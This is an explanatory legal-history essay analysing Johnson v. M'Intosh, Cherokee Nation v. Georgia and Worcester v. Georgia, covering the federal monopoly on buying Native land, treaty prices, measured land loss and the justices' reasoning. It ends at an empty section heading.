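A life estate is the right to possess land until a particular person dies, when the land passes to someone else. Native occupancy was similar in that one party lived on the land while another waited to own it, but a nation has no natural lifespan, so its occupancy could last forever. A life tenant may sell his interest to anyone, although the buyer must leave when the life ends. He may not strip the land of its value, because the next owner has an interest in its condition. In *Johnson*, Marshall reversed both rules for Native nations, which could use the land "according to their own discretion" but could not choose their buyer.

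Either side may end a tenancy at will whenever it likes, but under *Johnson* the government had to buy the land or conquer it. Some writers have called Indian title a tenancy at sufferance, the still weaker position of someone who stays on after his right to the land has expired. Kades thinks this is misleading as a description of the law, since Marshall called the nations rightful occupants, but adds that it may have been accurate as a description of power.

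Later judges described the right of occupancy in different ways, and Singer places two of their phrases side by side. In *Mitchel v. United States* (1835), the Supreme Court called the right "as sacred as the fee simple of the whites." In *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States* (1955), it referred to "permission from the whites to occupy." The second phrase fits a tenancy at will fairly well, but the first fits it poorly.

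The comparisons to a lease and a life estate also fail because those interests eventually end. The landlord, or the person who follows the life tenant, then takes possession. The government could wait indefinitely and never gain possession. Its fee became useful only when the nation left, so the cost of getting the nation to leave mattered a great deal.

### The only lawful buyer

Kades argues that the ban on private purchases made the land cheaper. In his view, colonial and American lawmakers chose rules that minimized the money, time and lives settlers would lose in acquiring the continent. He calls this "efficient expropriation." Economists usually call a rule efficient if it increases the combined wealth of everyone involved, but Kades means only that the rule was efficient for the colonizers. He thinks they would have been more brutal or more generous if either had further reduced the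 settlers' losses.

The discovery doctrine first discouraged rival European states from bidding for the same land. The rule in *Johnson* then stopped a country's own citizens from bidding against each other. Kades uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma to explain why a formal ban was necessary. In this dilemma, two people each do better by acting selfishly, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

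In a simple example, two buyers want two one-acre tracts of land, which they can resell for $3.00 an acre. If they agree not to compete, each buys one acre for two cents and makes $2.98. If they bid against each other, the price rises to $1.00 and each makes $2.00. If only one breaks the agreement, he buys both acres at $1.00 each and makes $4.00, while the other makes nothing. Each buyer therefore does better by bidding, whatever the other does. Kades probably understates the temptation to break the agreement, since a buyer competing against an offer of two cents would need to pay only slightly more.

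When both buyers bid, their combined profit falls from $5.96 to $4.00, and the $1.96 difference goes to the Native sellers. The government prevented this competition by making itself the only lawful buyer. Few people would pay much for a deed that no American court would enforce, so the government did not have to police every private bargain on the frontier. The Illinois and Wabash companies had faced no rival bidders in the 1770s, but Kades points out that large profits would soon have attracted some.

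Governments also worried about bidding against each other. Kades cites the United Colonies of New England, a confederation formed in 1643. It had eight commissioners, two from each colony, and six had to approve any action, so rival colonies could block an opportunistic land purchase. He regards the federal government's later control of dealings with Native nations as part of the same effort to keep a united front.

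Native leaders understood what an exclusive buyer would cost them. In August 1793, nations negotiating with federal commissioners replied that any agreement between the King and the United States about the right to buy their land concerned only those two parties. The nations considered themselves free to sell to whomever they pleased, and said that "we have never parted with such a power." Kades compares their position to that of a customer who never consented to a price-fixing agreement among suppliers but still bears its cost.

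### What a nation could hold out for

Invented figures can illustrate how much the rule could matter. A nation values 100,000 acres at $0.20 an acre, or $20,000 in total, and will not sell for less. Private buyers would pay up to $1.00 an acre, so competition among several of them should raise the price to about $100,000. A single buyer who bargains hard might pay little more than $20,000. The nation would then receive nearly $80,000 less, although the land and everyone's use for it are the same.

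Now suppose settlers move onto the neighboring land and drive away the game. The 100,000 acres are then worth only $0.10 an acre to the nation, and the single buyer's price falls to about $10,000. After 1820, the federal government resold public land for at least $1.25 an acre. If it eventually sold all 100,000 acres at that price, it would take in $125,000, about twelve times what it had paid. Surveying the land, running land offices and waiting for buyers would reduce its profit.

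This example's weak point is its assumption that a single buyer can push the price down to the seller's minimum. The nation is also the only seller of its land. Economists call this a bilateral monopoly, and the price can settle anywhere between the lowest amount the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay. Kades illustrates the problem with a disabled ship carrying $1,000,000 in gold and one passing ship that can save it at a cost of $10,000. Any payment between those two sums leaves both better off. Likewise, a nation that knew what the government could charge for its land might have held out for most of the $125,000.

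Kades therefore argues that the ban on private buyers would produce low prices only if the government was also the stronger bargainer, and he thinks it usually was. The threat of war capped the price, since the government would not pay more for land than it expected to spend taking it by force. Settlement near a nation's border steadily weakened the nation's bargaining position. According to Kades, settlers killed relatively few Native people in raids and massacres, but far more by spreading diseases such as smallpox. They also cleared forests, brought in European livestock and hunted heavily, which reduced the number of animals that many nations relied on for food and clothing.

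Marshall had described the same process in *Johnson*. As the settlers advanced, "the game fled into thicker and more unbroken forests, and the Indians followed." He treated their departure as the unavoidable result of two peoples living side by side. Kades replies that laws helped cause it. Governments offered settlers land on favorable terms. In 1807 Congress authorized the army to remove squatters from public and Native land, but it later rewarded many of them. From 1830, temporary acts let squatters on public land buy their plots at the minimum price, and in 1841 Congress made the policy permanent.

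Between 1790 and 1871, a nation was more likely to cede its land during the following decade if a neighboring county had even thin settlement. This fits Kades's account, but it does not prove that settlement caused the cessions, because some settlers may have chosen those places expecting a treaty soon.

A nation's bargaining position also depended on what would happen if it refused to sell. In the example above, the nation could go on living on its land, as *Johnson* allowed. In practice, federal negotiators often presented a worse alternative. Witgen (2023), in *Indian Country and the Origins of the United States*, writes that they told Native leaders a treaty was their only chance of being paid at all. He therefore considers the process coercive, even when it produced a signed agreement and a payment. Many of the white intermediaries who interpreted at these negotiations also collected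 debts from the nations' leaders. A nation that expected to lose the land anyway might accept far less than the land was worth to it.

### Was a low price the purpose of the rule?

The clearest rival explanation is that settlers wanted reliable titles. Little (2023) argues in *Order, Economy, and Legality* that settlers needed an orderly system for distributing Native land and turning it into private property, which scattered purchases from tribes could not provide. Overlapping deeds and fraud disputes would have made titles less reliable.

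Kades accepts that a single buyer made titles clearer, but he points to other ways to do this. The government could have required private buyers to negotiate at federal posts, prove that the sale was fair, mark clear boundaries and record their deeds. Or it could have auctioned the land on a nation's behalf, deducted its expenses and passed on the rest of the winning bid. An auction would have given settlers clear titles and Native sellers a competitive price. Instead, the government bought the land itself and kept the difference between the purchase and resale prices. This is good evidence that clear titles were not the whole reason for the rule.

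Another explanation is that the ban kept the peace. Marshall wrote that the Crown had restrained settlers because the nations were "too powerful and brave not to be dreaded as formidable enemies." Fraudulent private purchases could start wars, and the Crown had complained of such frauds in the Proclamation of 1763. This motive fits Kades's theory, since avoiding war also saved money and lives. But it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any restraint that settlers accepted could be explained the same way.

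In *Johnson*, Marshall never mentioned the rule's effect on prices. Kades does not think he had to, because judges can adopt an established custom without seeing its economic purpose. The evidence for that purpose therefore comes mainly from the rule's effects and from the alternatives that governments did not choose. Whatever the lawmakers intended, a Native nation that could sell to only one buyer had less bargaining power than one that could invite rival offers.

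### Prices paid and land lost

Kades reports that Native nations typically received about two cents an acre or less for their land when the statutory minimum for resale was $2.00, so the government paid about one percent or less of its own minimum price. Felix Cohen, a founder of the academic study of federal Indian law, argued in 1947 that the United States had paid for almost every square foot of its territory and had generally tried to deal with Native nations fairly. But paying for the land does not by itself show fair dealing, because fairness also depends on the price.

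Some nations were promised more. Treaties Matter's *1851 Dakota Land Cession Treaties*, an educational web page, describes two treaties in which the Dakota sold most of their land for $3,750,000. This was an estimated twelve cents an acre, roughly a tenth of the federal minimum price of $1.25. The government was to pay over several decades, and the Dakota received little of the money. The Senate also removed the article that let them keep a strip of land twenty miles wide along the Minnesota River, although later legislation restored it.

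In California in 1851, more than a hundred nations signed eighteen treaties under which they would have given up about 66.5 million acres in exchange for reservations totaling about 8.5 million acres and other promises. The Senate refused to ratify the treaties, and the nations lost the land without compensation. Average treaty prices therefore make the government's record look better than it was, because they omit land taken without payment and count money that never arrived.

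*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*, by Farrell, Burow and colleagues (*Science*, 2021, later corrected), provides the most comprehensive measurement of land loss. It compares the earliest documented lands of Native nations in the contiguous United States with the lands that federal or state governments recognize today. The area with at least one nation present fell from about 7.0 million square kilometers to about 427,000, a loss of 93.9 percent.

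Their other main figure, 98.9 percent, is based on adding up each nation's territory separately. Several nations often used the same land, together or at different times, so a place associated with five nations counts five times in the total. The figure is useful for judging the nations' combined land loss, but it does not mean that Native people lost 98.9 percent of the country's surface.

Farrell and colleagues also found that 42.1 percent of the nations in their historical data have no recognized land today. Those that still have land hold, on average, 2.6 percent of their historical area. Their present lands are less likely to lie above oil and gas deposits.

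These estimates are approximate. The researchers mapped historical territory by county, so they counted a nation as present in a whole county even if it used only part of it. They mapped present-day land much more precisely, and this difference may exaggerate the loss. But they warn that gaps in the records probably lead them to underestimate how much land Native people once held. Their present-day total also includes census areas in Oklahoma where much of the land does not belong to a Native nation.

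The study cannot show how much of the loss resulted from *Johnson* or from the ban on private buyers, because it covers land lost by any means, including treaty and war. Some of those losses came long before 1823 and many came long afterwards. Farrell and colleagues cite a common estimate that Native nations lost 90 million acres (about 364,000 square kilometers) after the Dawes Act of 1887, under which the government divided reservations into individual parcels. That is nearly as much as all the Native land the study counts today.

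By the early twentieth century, the government may have used the security of settlers' titles to make the loss of Native land permanent. Allen and Leonard (2022) compared individual homestead claims with federal land cessions in sixteen western states. They argue that the government used homesteading to fill former treaty land with settlers when it expected to face Native nations in court. Their evidence fits this explanation but does not prove the government's motive. If they are right, a nation could win its case and still not recover the land, because settlers already owned it.

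## Why was the Cherokee Nation called a "domestic dependent nation" and turned away?

In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), eight years after *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, the Cherokee Nation asked the Supreme Court to protect its land from the state of Georgia. No Native nation had taken part in *Johnson*, although that case also concerned Native title.

The dispute grew out of two federal promises about the same land. In the Treaty of Holston (1791), the United States guaranteed the Cherokee all the land they had not ceded. In the Compact of 1802, Georgia gave up its western claims, and the United States promised in return to extinguish Indian title inside Georgia's remaining borders, for Georgia's benefit and at federal expense, as soon as it could obtain the land "peaceably" and "on reasonable terms." The United States could keep both promises as long as the Cherokee were willing to sell.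 They made large cessions in 1817 and 1819, and then resolved to cede no more.

In December 1827, a committee complained in the Georgia Legislature's *Georgia Lands Occupied by the Cherokee Indians* that the federal government had taught the Cherokee to farm, and had attached them "so firmly to their country and to their homes" that they might never leave. The committee argued that Georgia did not have to wait, because Britain had gained both the soil and the sovereignty by discovery, Native possession "was only permission," and Georgia had taken over Britain's rights in the Revolution.

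The committee cited *Fletcher v. Peck* for the principle that Indian title is "only permissive and temporary," but Marshall had written that all courts must respect it until it was legitimately extinguished. The committee also warned that an argument against Georgia's claim would defeat "the title by which every foot of land in the United States is held." Marshall had defended the discovery doctrine in similar terms in *Johnson*, but the committee left out his holding that the nations were rightful occupants.

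The Cherokee could read all this in their own newspaper, the Cherokee Phoenix, which reprinted the first part as *Of a Joint Committee in the Legislature of Georgia* (1828). In that version, the committee says the United States must obtain the land "no matter how much treasure or blood may be expended." A writer in the paper replied that the government had already bought three quarters of the land in question for Georgia and had repeatedly offered to buy the rest. This seems the better reading of the Compact, because Georgia had accepted a promise to buy the land peaceably, and the Cherokee could refuse to sell.

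The Cherokee had meanwhile written their refusal into their constitution. According to ICT, a Native news outlet, twenty-four delegates opened their convention on July 4, 1827, to signal their independence. They modeled their government partly on the United States government. The text in the Cherokee Phoenix declares that the nation's boundaries "shall forever hereafter remain unalterably the same." The Cherokee Nation also made its land common property, while houses, fields and other improvements belonged to the citizens who held them. An individual Cherokee therefore had no land to sell to Georgia.

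### Georgia's laws and the choice of court

Georgia's legislature soon acted on the committee's theory. On December 20, 1828, the governor approved an act adding the Cherokee territory to five Georgia counties and extending state law over it. A second act, of December 19, 1829, annulled all Cherokee laws. According to the nation's complaint, summarized in the U.S. Supreme Court's report of the case, Cherokee officials who carried out a death sentence under their own law would hang for murder. No Cherokee living in the nation could testify in a Georgia court against a white person who lived outside it.

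In December 1830 the Georgia legislature ordered a survey of the Cherokee territory so that the state could distribute it to its own people by lottery. Individual Cherokee could stay for the time being on the lots where they lived and had made improvements. The legislature also authorized the governor to seize the gold mines, and a Cherokee who worked them risked hard labor in the state penitentiary.

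Congress had passed the Indian Removal Act on May 28, 1830. It offered nations living within the states land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their own. The exchange was voluntary, and Congress specified that the act did not authorize violating existing treaties. The Cherokee declined. Some Cherokee had moved to the Arkansas River in 1808 and 1809 with the president's assurances, but a treaty of 1828 required them to move again.

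Georgia's laws left the Cherokee much less free to choose to stay, because anyone who stayed would lose the protection of Cherokee government. The Cherokee asked President Andrew Jackson to enforce the treaty guarantees. He answered that the president "has no power to protect them against the laws of Georgia." The commander of the federal troops then told John Ross, the principal chief, that the troops would help Georgia's officers enforce those laws.

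The Cherokee Nation hired William Wirt, a former United States Attorney General. One way to challenge Georgia's laws was to wait until a state court convicted a Cherokee defendant and then seek a writ of error, an order that would bring the judgment to the Supreme Court for review. The Cherokee alleged that Georgia was keeping their cases from reaching a final decision to prevent such review.

The case of George Tassel, also known as Corn Tassel, did reach a final sentence. Georgia had arrested him in Cherokee territory, and a state court condemned him to death. Marshall allowed a writ of error. The governor passed it to the legislature, which resolved that the Supreme Court had no jurisdiction and advised him to carry out the sentence immediately. Georgia hanged Tassel before the Supreme Court could review his case.

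According to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *The Cherokee Nation Cases (1831-1832)*, Wirt expected little sympathy from Georgia's courts and thought a suit in a lower federal court might involve Jackson or his cabinet. He therefore sued Georgia directly in the Supreme Court. The Constitution gives that court original jurisdiction, the power to hear a case from the start, when a state is a party.

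The Eleventh Amendment bars individuals from other states or countries from suing a state in federal court. As Justice William Johnson explained, only another American state or a foreign state could therefore bring such a suit against Georgia. The Cherokee Nation was not an American state, so Wirt had to show that it was a foreign state.

Ross signed the bill, or written complaint. The Cherokee asked for an injunction forbidding Georgia's officers to enforce state law in their territory. They also challenged Marshall's 1823 account of discovery. The crew of an English ship, they said, had sailed by and "looked upon the face of that coast without even landing." At most, they argued, such a voyage gave England the right to buy the land ahead of other Europeans, and the Cherokee had never agreed even to that.

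Georgia sent nobody to argue its side. The Court heard the case on March 12, 1831, and dismissed it six days later by four votes to two, according to Ballotpedia's *The Cherokee Nation vs. the State of Georgia (1831)*. Brannen, Hanes and Shaw note in *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia 1831* that Justice Gabriel Duvall did not participate.

### A state, but not a foreign one

In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia*, Marshall wrote that one could hardly imagine a case more likely to arouse a court's sympathy. But he first had to decide whether the Court had jurisdiction, the legal power to hear the case. He split that question into whether the Cherokee were a state and whether they were a foreign one.

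Marshall agreed with Wirt on the first part. The Cherokee were "a distinct political society" that could run its own affairs and govern itself. The United States had made treaties with them and held them responsible, as a people, for keeping those treaties. Congress and the president had thus recognized the Cherokee as a state, and Marshall thought the courts had to accept this.

Wirt argued that if the Cherokee Nation was a state, it must be a foreign one, because its members owed no allegiance to the United States and were therefore aliens. Marshall replied that the relation between the United States and the Native nations was unlike any other. Their territory lay within the boundaries of the United States, and in their treaties they had accepted its protection and given it the sole right to regulate their trade. Other countries accepted this arrangement, and everyone would treat a foreign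 power's attempt to buy Cherokee land or form an alliance with the Cherokee as an invasion of American territory.

Marshall therefore suggested that such nations "may, more correctly, perhaps, be denominated domestic dependent nations." By this he meant nations that govern themselves within the United States but are not foreign states. He wrote that they "occupy a territory to which we assert a title independent of their will," and that this title would take effect in possession when their own right of possession ended. Until then they were "in a state of pupilage," and their relation to the United States resembled "that of a ward to his guardian."

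Marshall also argued from the Constitution's commerce clause, which empowers Congress to regulate trade "with foreign nations, and among the several states, and with the Indian tribes." If the framers had thought of the tribes as foreign nations, he reasoned, they would have written "foreign nations, including the Indian tribes." He presumed they kept this distinction when they later opened the federal courts to foreign states.

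The commerce clause is the best support for Marshall's conclusion because it is part of the Constitution, the document he had to interpret. He also suggested that in 1787 it had perhaps never occurred to any Native person to appeal to an American court. That point has little force, because the Constitution clearly allowed foreign states to sue American states, even though Justice Smith Thompson, who dissented, knew of no case in which one had done so.

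Marshall's reliance on an American title "independent of their will" is also open to objection, because the Cherokee had come to court partly to dispute that title. He used one side's claim to help decide that the other side was not foreign and so could not be heard, even though a government's claim to a neighbor's land does not ordinarily make the neighbor part of its own country.

Marshall went somewhat further in the Cherokee's favor on land rights than he had in *Johnson*, where he had said that the government could end Native occupancy by purchase or conquest. He now wrote that the nations had an "unquestionable" right to their lands until they gave it up "by a voluntary cession to our government." The United States held its future title without Cherokee consent, but on this wording it needed their consent to take possession.

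Marshall did not apply this rule to Georgia's survey and lottery. He found that the Cherokee were not a foreign state, and so held that a Native nation "cannot maintain an action in the courts of the United States." He also doubted whether a court could properly restrain Georgia's legislature and its use of physical force, but did not decide the question. He concluded that if the Cherokee had rights, "this is not the tribunal in which those rights are to be asserted."

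The Cherokee had no other court they could realistically turn to. Georgia's courts applied the laws the Cherokee were challenging, and those laws barred them from testifying. The president had refused to help. The Court had recognized the nation's right to its land in principle, but the nation could not sue to enforce it.

### The justices who wanted to say less, or more

Justice Johnson agreed that the Cherokee could not sue, but he gave them a much weaker right to their land. He emphasized the Treaty of Hopewell (1785), in which American commissioners had "allotted" the Cherokee a boundary "for their hunting grounds." He saw this as a conqueror's grant to a defeated people. He thought the Cherokee held their soil by "the feeble tenure of hunting grounds," although he admitted that their new government was among the most approved forms. He did not explain why his view had changed since *Fletcher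 v. Peck*, twenty-one years earlier, when he had written that the nations west of Georgia kept absolute ownership of their soil.

Johnson was unusually frank about why Cherokee farming troubled Georgia. A preemption right is valuable only if the holders of the land will one day sell. Johnson reasoned that hunters would move on when the game ran out, so "the hunter state bore within itself the promise of vacating the territory." Farmers would stay and multiply, making Georgia's right to buy worthless. He therefore doubted that the United States could ever have meant to promote permanent Cherokee farms. But an exclusive right to buy something does not normally entitle the buyer to prevent the owner from becoming less willing to sell.

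Johnson preferred to dismiss the case as political. The Cherokee alleged that one sovereign had invaded another, which he called "war in disguise." He compared it to Maine sending its magistrates to govern the British province of New Brunswick. He also said that federal law already made trespass on Cherokee land a crime and that no Georgia law could justify breaking it, so the remedy lay in another court or another kind of action. That remedy depended on federal officials, who had just told the Cherokee they would not act.

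Justice Henry Baldwin thought there was "no plaintiff in this suit." If the Cherokee were a foreign state, he argued, so was every other tribe with a treaty, and "countless tribes" would rush to the federal courts. He pointed out that Congress had put Native affairs under the War Department and had never treated them as foreign affairs. In his view, the Cherokee had given up any sovereignty they once had when they let Congress manage their affairs, and Georgia's authority over their territory was supreme.

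Yet Baldwin described Native rights of occupancy "as sacred as the fee-simple, absolute title of the whites." The Supreme Court used nearly the same words in *Mitchel v. United States* four years later. Because he separated property from government, Baldwin saw no conflict in holding that the Cherokee had a right to live on their land but that Georgia could still govern them there. They would have been like private landholders, except that they could not sell without permission and had no standing as a nation to defend their land.

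### Thompson's dissent

Thompson, joined by Justice Joseph Story, thought that the Cherokee were a foreign state and that the Court should grant an injunction. His opinion in *The case of the Cherokee Nation against the State of Georgia*, which the Cherokee's newspaper printed that July, began from the writings of Emer de Vattel, the Swiss authority on international law, who had held that a weak state may put itself under a stronger one's protection and remain sovereign, provided it keeps the right to govern itself. The Cherokee had done this. The United States had never conquered and absorbed them as subjects, and every war between them had ended in a treaty.

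Thompson then argued that "foreign" refers to a separate government rather than a distant place, so it made no difference that Georgia surrounded the Cherokee. American courts already treated a bill of exchange, a written order to pay money, as foreign if someone in one state drew it on a person in another. If Spaniards had lived on the same land under their own government and made the same treaties, he wrote, everyone would consider them a foreign nation.

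He thought Marshall's reading of the commerce clause relied too heavily on word choice. The framers might have named the tribes separately because the Articles of Confederation had done so, or to ensure that Congress could regulate trade with one tribe within a larger nation. The Constitution also uses "nation," "state" and "power" for the same thing in different clauses. These explanations are plausible and weaken Marshall's inference, but they do not refute it.

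Thompson's strongest argument concerned the treaties. The Cherokee had given up land in exchange for the federal guarantees, so he found it "a strange inconsistency" to recognize their power to make such a contract while denying them the power to enforce it. The Constitution extends federal judicial power to cases arising under treaties. The Supreme Court Historical Society notes that the Court's decision did not mention this part of the Cherokee's case.

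He also addressed the concern that the dispute was political. He conceded that a court might be unable to restore the Cherokee government, but said it could protect Cherokee property. For that purpose it was "immaterial" whether the Cherokee owned the land absolutely or had only a right of occupancy, because Georgia was violating their possession either way. Georgia's mine and survey laws broke the treaties and the federal trade act of 1802, and an injunction could stop the state from enforcing those laws.

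Thompson wrote that Native occupancy belonged to the nations "as a matter of right, and not by mere indulgence," which contradicted the Georgia committee's theory that they occupied the land by permission. He also argued that Georgia had acknowledged Indian title when it accepted the United States' promise, in the Compact of 1802, to extinguish that title, and that the Cherokee had never promised to give it up.

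### Which propositions had a majority?

Six justices took part, so a proposition needed four votes. John McLean joined Marshall's opinion and wrote nothing himself.

| Proposition | Justices who agreed | The other justices |
|---|---|---|
| The Cherokee were not a foreign state and could not bring this suit | Marshall, McLean, Johnson, Baldwin | Thompson and Story disagreed |
| The Cherokee were a state in the sense of a distinct, self-governing society | Marshall, McLean, Thompson, Story | Baldwin disagreed and Johnson had strong doubts |
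| "Domestic dependent nation" was the right name for them | Marshall, McLean | Thompson and Story thought them foreign; Johnson and Baldwin thought them tribes |
| The Cherokee had some lawful right to occupy their land | All six | |
| The whole claim was too political for a court | Johnson | Marshall and McLean left this open, Baldwin did not reach it, and Thompson and Story disagreed |
| Georgia's mine and survey laws were invalid | Thompson, Story | The other four did not decide |

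Only two justices therefore supported the famous phrase "domestic dependent nations," and Marshall himself qualified it with "perhaps." The phrase was also unnecessary to the result, since the Court only had to hold that the Cherokee were not a foreign state. Four justices agreed that the Cherokee were a state of some kind, but two of them dissented from the dismissal.

### What the category kept and took away

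Marshall's category of "domestic dependent nation" gave the Cherokee more than Georgia was willing to concede. As a nation, the Cherokee governed themselves, so they were not simply Georgia residents living on public land. They could make treaties, which override conflicting state law under the Constitution. They depended on the United States, which had promised to protect them, rather than on Georgia. They had a right to their land until they chose to give it up. None of this stopped Georgia in 1831, because Marshall had described these rights without ruling on whether Georgia had violated them.

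The most immediate loss was the right to sue as a foreign state. The Cherokee also could not form alliances with other countries or sell land to them. The Court had already ruled in 1823, under the doctrine of discovery, that Native nations could sell their land only to the United States. In 1831 Marshall treated this restriction as part of their political dependence, so another country's attempt to buy the land would be not only invalid but also an act of hostility.

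For the Cherokee, part of this restriction had a simpler basis. In the Treaty of Holston, they had agreed not to hold treaties with any foreign power, individual state or private citizen. An owner can accept such a limit by contract and still be the owner. Marshall's claim of a title "independent of their will" went further because it did not depend on their agreement.

The comparison to a ward also left out many of the protections of ordinary guardianship. A guardian normally manages a ward's property for the ward's benefit, answers to a court, and can sue for the property's return if someone takes it. A child's guardianship ends when the child grows up. The United States, however, claimed the underlying title to Cherokee land, its president declined to defend that land, and the Cherokee could not go to court alone. Marshall said only that the relation "resembles" guardianship, and he did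 not say what the United States owed the Cherokee or when their pupilage would end. Later courts treated the comparison as a source of congressional power.

Marshall wrote that the "mere question of right" to the land might perhaps be decided "in a proper case, with proper parties." The dismissal prevented the nation from suing as a foreign state, but it did not affect the writ of error that Tassel had used. A person convicted under Georgia's new laws could still ask the Supreme Court to decide whether those laws were valid in Cherokee territory.

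## Why did the victory in Worcester v. Georgia not keep the Cherokee on their land?

In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, a year after it had refused to hear the Cherokee Nation's own challenge to those laws. But the judgment only reversed the conviction of the missionary from Vermont who had brought the case, and did not order Georgia off Cherokee land. In 1838 the United States Army forced most of the Cherokee to leave under a treaty their government had rejected.

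### How a conviction brought the question back

On December 22, 1830, Georgia's legislature made it a crime for white people to live in the Cherokee Nation after March 1, 1831, unless they had a license from the governor and had sworn to support Georgia's constitution and laws. The penalty was at least four years' hard labor. The act, reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Worcester v. Georgia*, exempted government agents, white women, males under twenty-one, and anyone renting a farm that a Cherokee family had given up to go west. According to the introduction to a teaching edition of Marshall's opinion, legislators wanted to get rid of missionaries who were helping the Cherokee resist removal.

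Samuel Worcester was one of these missionaries. He lived at New Echota, the Cherokee capital, where he was translating the Bible and had helped found the Cherokee Phoenix. Georgia's guard arrested him in March 1831, but a judge released him because he was the local postmaster and so arguably a federal agent. Andrew Jackson's administration then dismissed him as postmaster, and the guard arrested him again in July.

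A jury convicted Worcester on September 15, 1831, and the court sentenced him the same day to four years' hard labor. Ten other men received the same sentence. Georgia offered all eleven men pardons if they would obey the law, and nine accepted. Worcester and Elizur Butler, a missionary physician, went to the penitentiary so that the Supreme Court could hear their case.

The Cherokee Nation could sue Georgia in the Supreme Court only if it was a foreign state. Worcester did not face this requirement because he was asking the Court to review Georgia's prosecution of him. Section 25 of the Judiciary Act of 1789 allowed this review if the state court had rejected a right claimed under a federal treaty or statute, or had upheld a state law challenged as conflicting with federal law. Worcester had pleaded that he lived among the Cherokee with the president's authority and their permission, and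 that Georgia's act violated twelve treaties and the federal trade act of 1802. When the Georgia court overruled this plea, it gave the Supreme Court jurisdiction.

George Tassel had also appealed to the Supreme Court, but Georgia hanged him before the justices could hear his case. Worcester was sentenced to prison, which left them time to hear his. His side notified Governor Wilson Lumpkin of the case in November 1831, and Georgia again sent nobody to argue.

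The Court ruled for Worcester on March 3, 1832, probably by a vote of five to one. The introduction to one edition of Marshall's opinion gives the vote as six to one, but Justice William Johnson was absent that term.

### The discovery doctrine, restated

In 1831 the Cherokee had mocked the idea that an English crew could acquire their country by looking at the coast. In *Worcester*, Marshall similarly asked whether Europeans had gained property in the soil as far as the Pacific "by sailing along the coast, and occasionally landing on it." He found the idea hard to comprehend.

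Marshall then quoted his own sentence from *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, that discovery gave title against all other European governments. This time he treated this principle as an agreement that bound only the governments that had made it. It settled which of them could buy land in a given region, but it could not cancel the rights of people who had never agreed to it. In 1823 he had inferred limits on the inhabitants from an agreement among Europeans, and he now largely gave up that inference.

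The two opinions differ on nearly every point that bears on Native rights. The middle column below gives Marshall's position in *Johnson*, and the right-hand column his position in *Worcester*.

| Subject | *Johnson* (1823) | *Worcester* (1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of discovery on the inhabitants | It impaired their rights "to a considerable extent" | It "could not affect the rights of those already in possession" |
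| Power to sell land | Discovery took away their power to sell to whomever they pleased | The exclusive right to buy did not rest on denying "the right of the possessor to sell" |
| Royal charters | They conveyed the soil, subject to Native occupancy | They were "blank paper so far as the rights of the natives were concerned" |
| Conquest | Britain had made good its claims "by the sword" as far as the Mississippi | The King bought land from willing sellers and "never coerced a surrender" |
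| Self-government | To govern Native people "as a distinct people was impossible" | Britain considered them nations capable of governing themselves |
| How occupancy ends | By purchase or by conquest | By the United States, "with their consent" |
| Who may buy | Only the government that holds the discoverer's right | The same |

Marshall reversed himself most sharply on the charters. He now called it an "extravagant and absurd idea" that they had given a few coastal settlements lawful power to occupy the land from sea to sea. The King had granted only what he could rightfully claim, "the exclusive right of purchasing such lands as the natives were willing to sell."

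If so, the Crown had never owned the fee in unpurchased land and could not have passed it to Georgia or the United States. Justice Johnson had reached that conclusion in his separate opinion in *Fletcher v. Peck*. Marshall did not draw it, and he did not say he was overruling anything. Worcester's conviction depended on who governed Cherokee territory, so the Court did not have to decide who held the fee. Marshall's new account of discovery can therefore be criticized, like his old one, as mostly dicta.

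The history in Worcester is not clearly more reliable than the history in Johnson v. M'Intosh. Marshall used many of the same charters and treaties to reach nearly the opposite result. He wrote that the Crown had given its colonies the power to wage war only for defense, not for conquest, although he had just quoted a clause in Connecticut's charter that allowed the colony, on just cause, "to invade and destroy the natives." He also repeated that conquest gives rights which the world concedes once the conqueror is in possession, but he denied that anyone had conquered the Cherokee.

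*Worcester* left the exclusive right to buy Native land in place. Marshall called the ban on dealing with other European powers the "single exception" to the nations' original rights, one imposed by "irresistible power." The decision made a nation's right to refuse a sale much clearer, but the nation could still sell to only one buyer, so its bargaining position was the same as before.

### Reading the treaties as the Cherokee would have

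Marshall next considered what the Cherokee had given up by treaty. In the Treaty of Hopewell, which Justice Johnson had read as a conqueror's grant, the American commissioners "give peace" to the Cherokee and speak of land "allotted" to them as hunting grounds. Marshall examined each phrase.

Marshall pointed out that both sides had wanted peace, and that the American commissioners had traveled to Hopewell to get it. The Cherokee chiefs had signed with marks and probably relied on an interpreter. Marshall doubted that they would have distinguished "allotted" from "marked out," since the negotiation was about a boundary and they were the ones ceding land. He gave the phrase "hunting grounds" little weight because hunting was then the main use of the land, and the United States had no reason to care if a village or a cornfield interrupted it.

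The most dangerous phrase was in the ninth article, which gave Congress the sole right of regulating trade with the Cherokee and "managing all their affairs." Georgia's supporters could read this as a surrender of self-government, but Marshall thought it covered only affairs connected with trade. He did not believe the Cherokee had meant to let the United States dictate their future land sales through a phrase "slipped into an article" on another subject. If the commissioners had wanted to end the nation's political existence, he added, they would have said so openly.

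This method of reading gives the weaker party the benefit of the doubt about words the stronger party chose. McLean's concurrence stated as a general rule that courts should never interpret treaty language to the Indians' disadvantage, and should give more weight to what the Cherokee understood than to the "critical meaning" of the words. The rule is fair to people negotiating in a foreign language, although Marshall supported it partly by assuming that the chiefs were poor judges of what they signed.

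The Treaty of Holston (1791) required less interpretation. It drew a boundary between the United States and the Cherokee Nation, guaranteed the Cherokee all the land they had not ceded, and required American citizens to carry passports to enter. The Cherokee also placed themselves under the protection of the United States. In his 1831 opinion, Marshall had compared such dependence to that of a ward on a guardian, but he now compared it to that of an ally on a stronger neighbor and wrote that "protection does not imply the destruction of the protected." Like Justice Smith Thompson the year before, he cited Vattel to show that a protected state can still be a state.

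Marshall concluded that the Cherokee Nation was a distinct community in whose territory "the laws of Georgia can have no force," and that Georgia's citizens could enter that territory only with Cherokee consent or under federal treaties and laws. He wrote that the Court had the power to reverse the conviction because Georgia's act conflicted with the Constitution, the treaties and the act of 1802. If Georgia had merely legislated outside its own territory, the Court would have lacked that power.

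The victory was narrow because the ruling protected the Cherokee from Georgia on the ground that federal law displaced state law. Marshall placed no similar limit on Congress or on the makers of future treaties, beyond stating that Native title ended by consent.

### McLean's reservations and Baldwin's dissent

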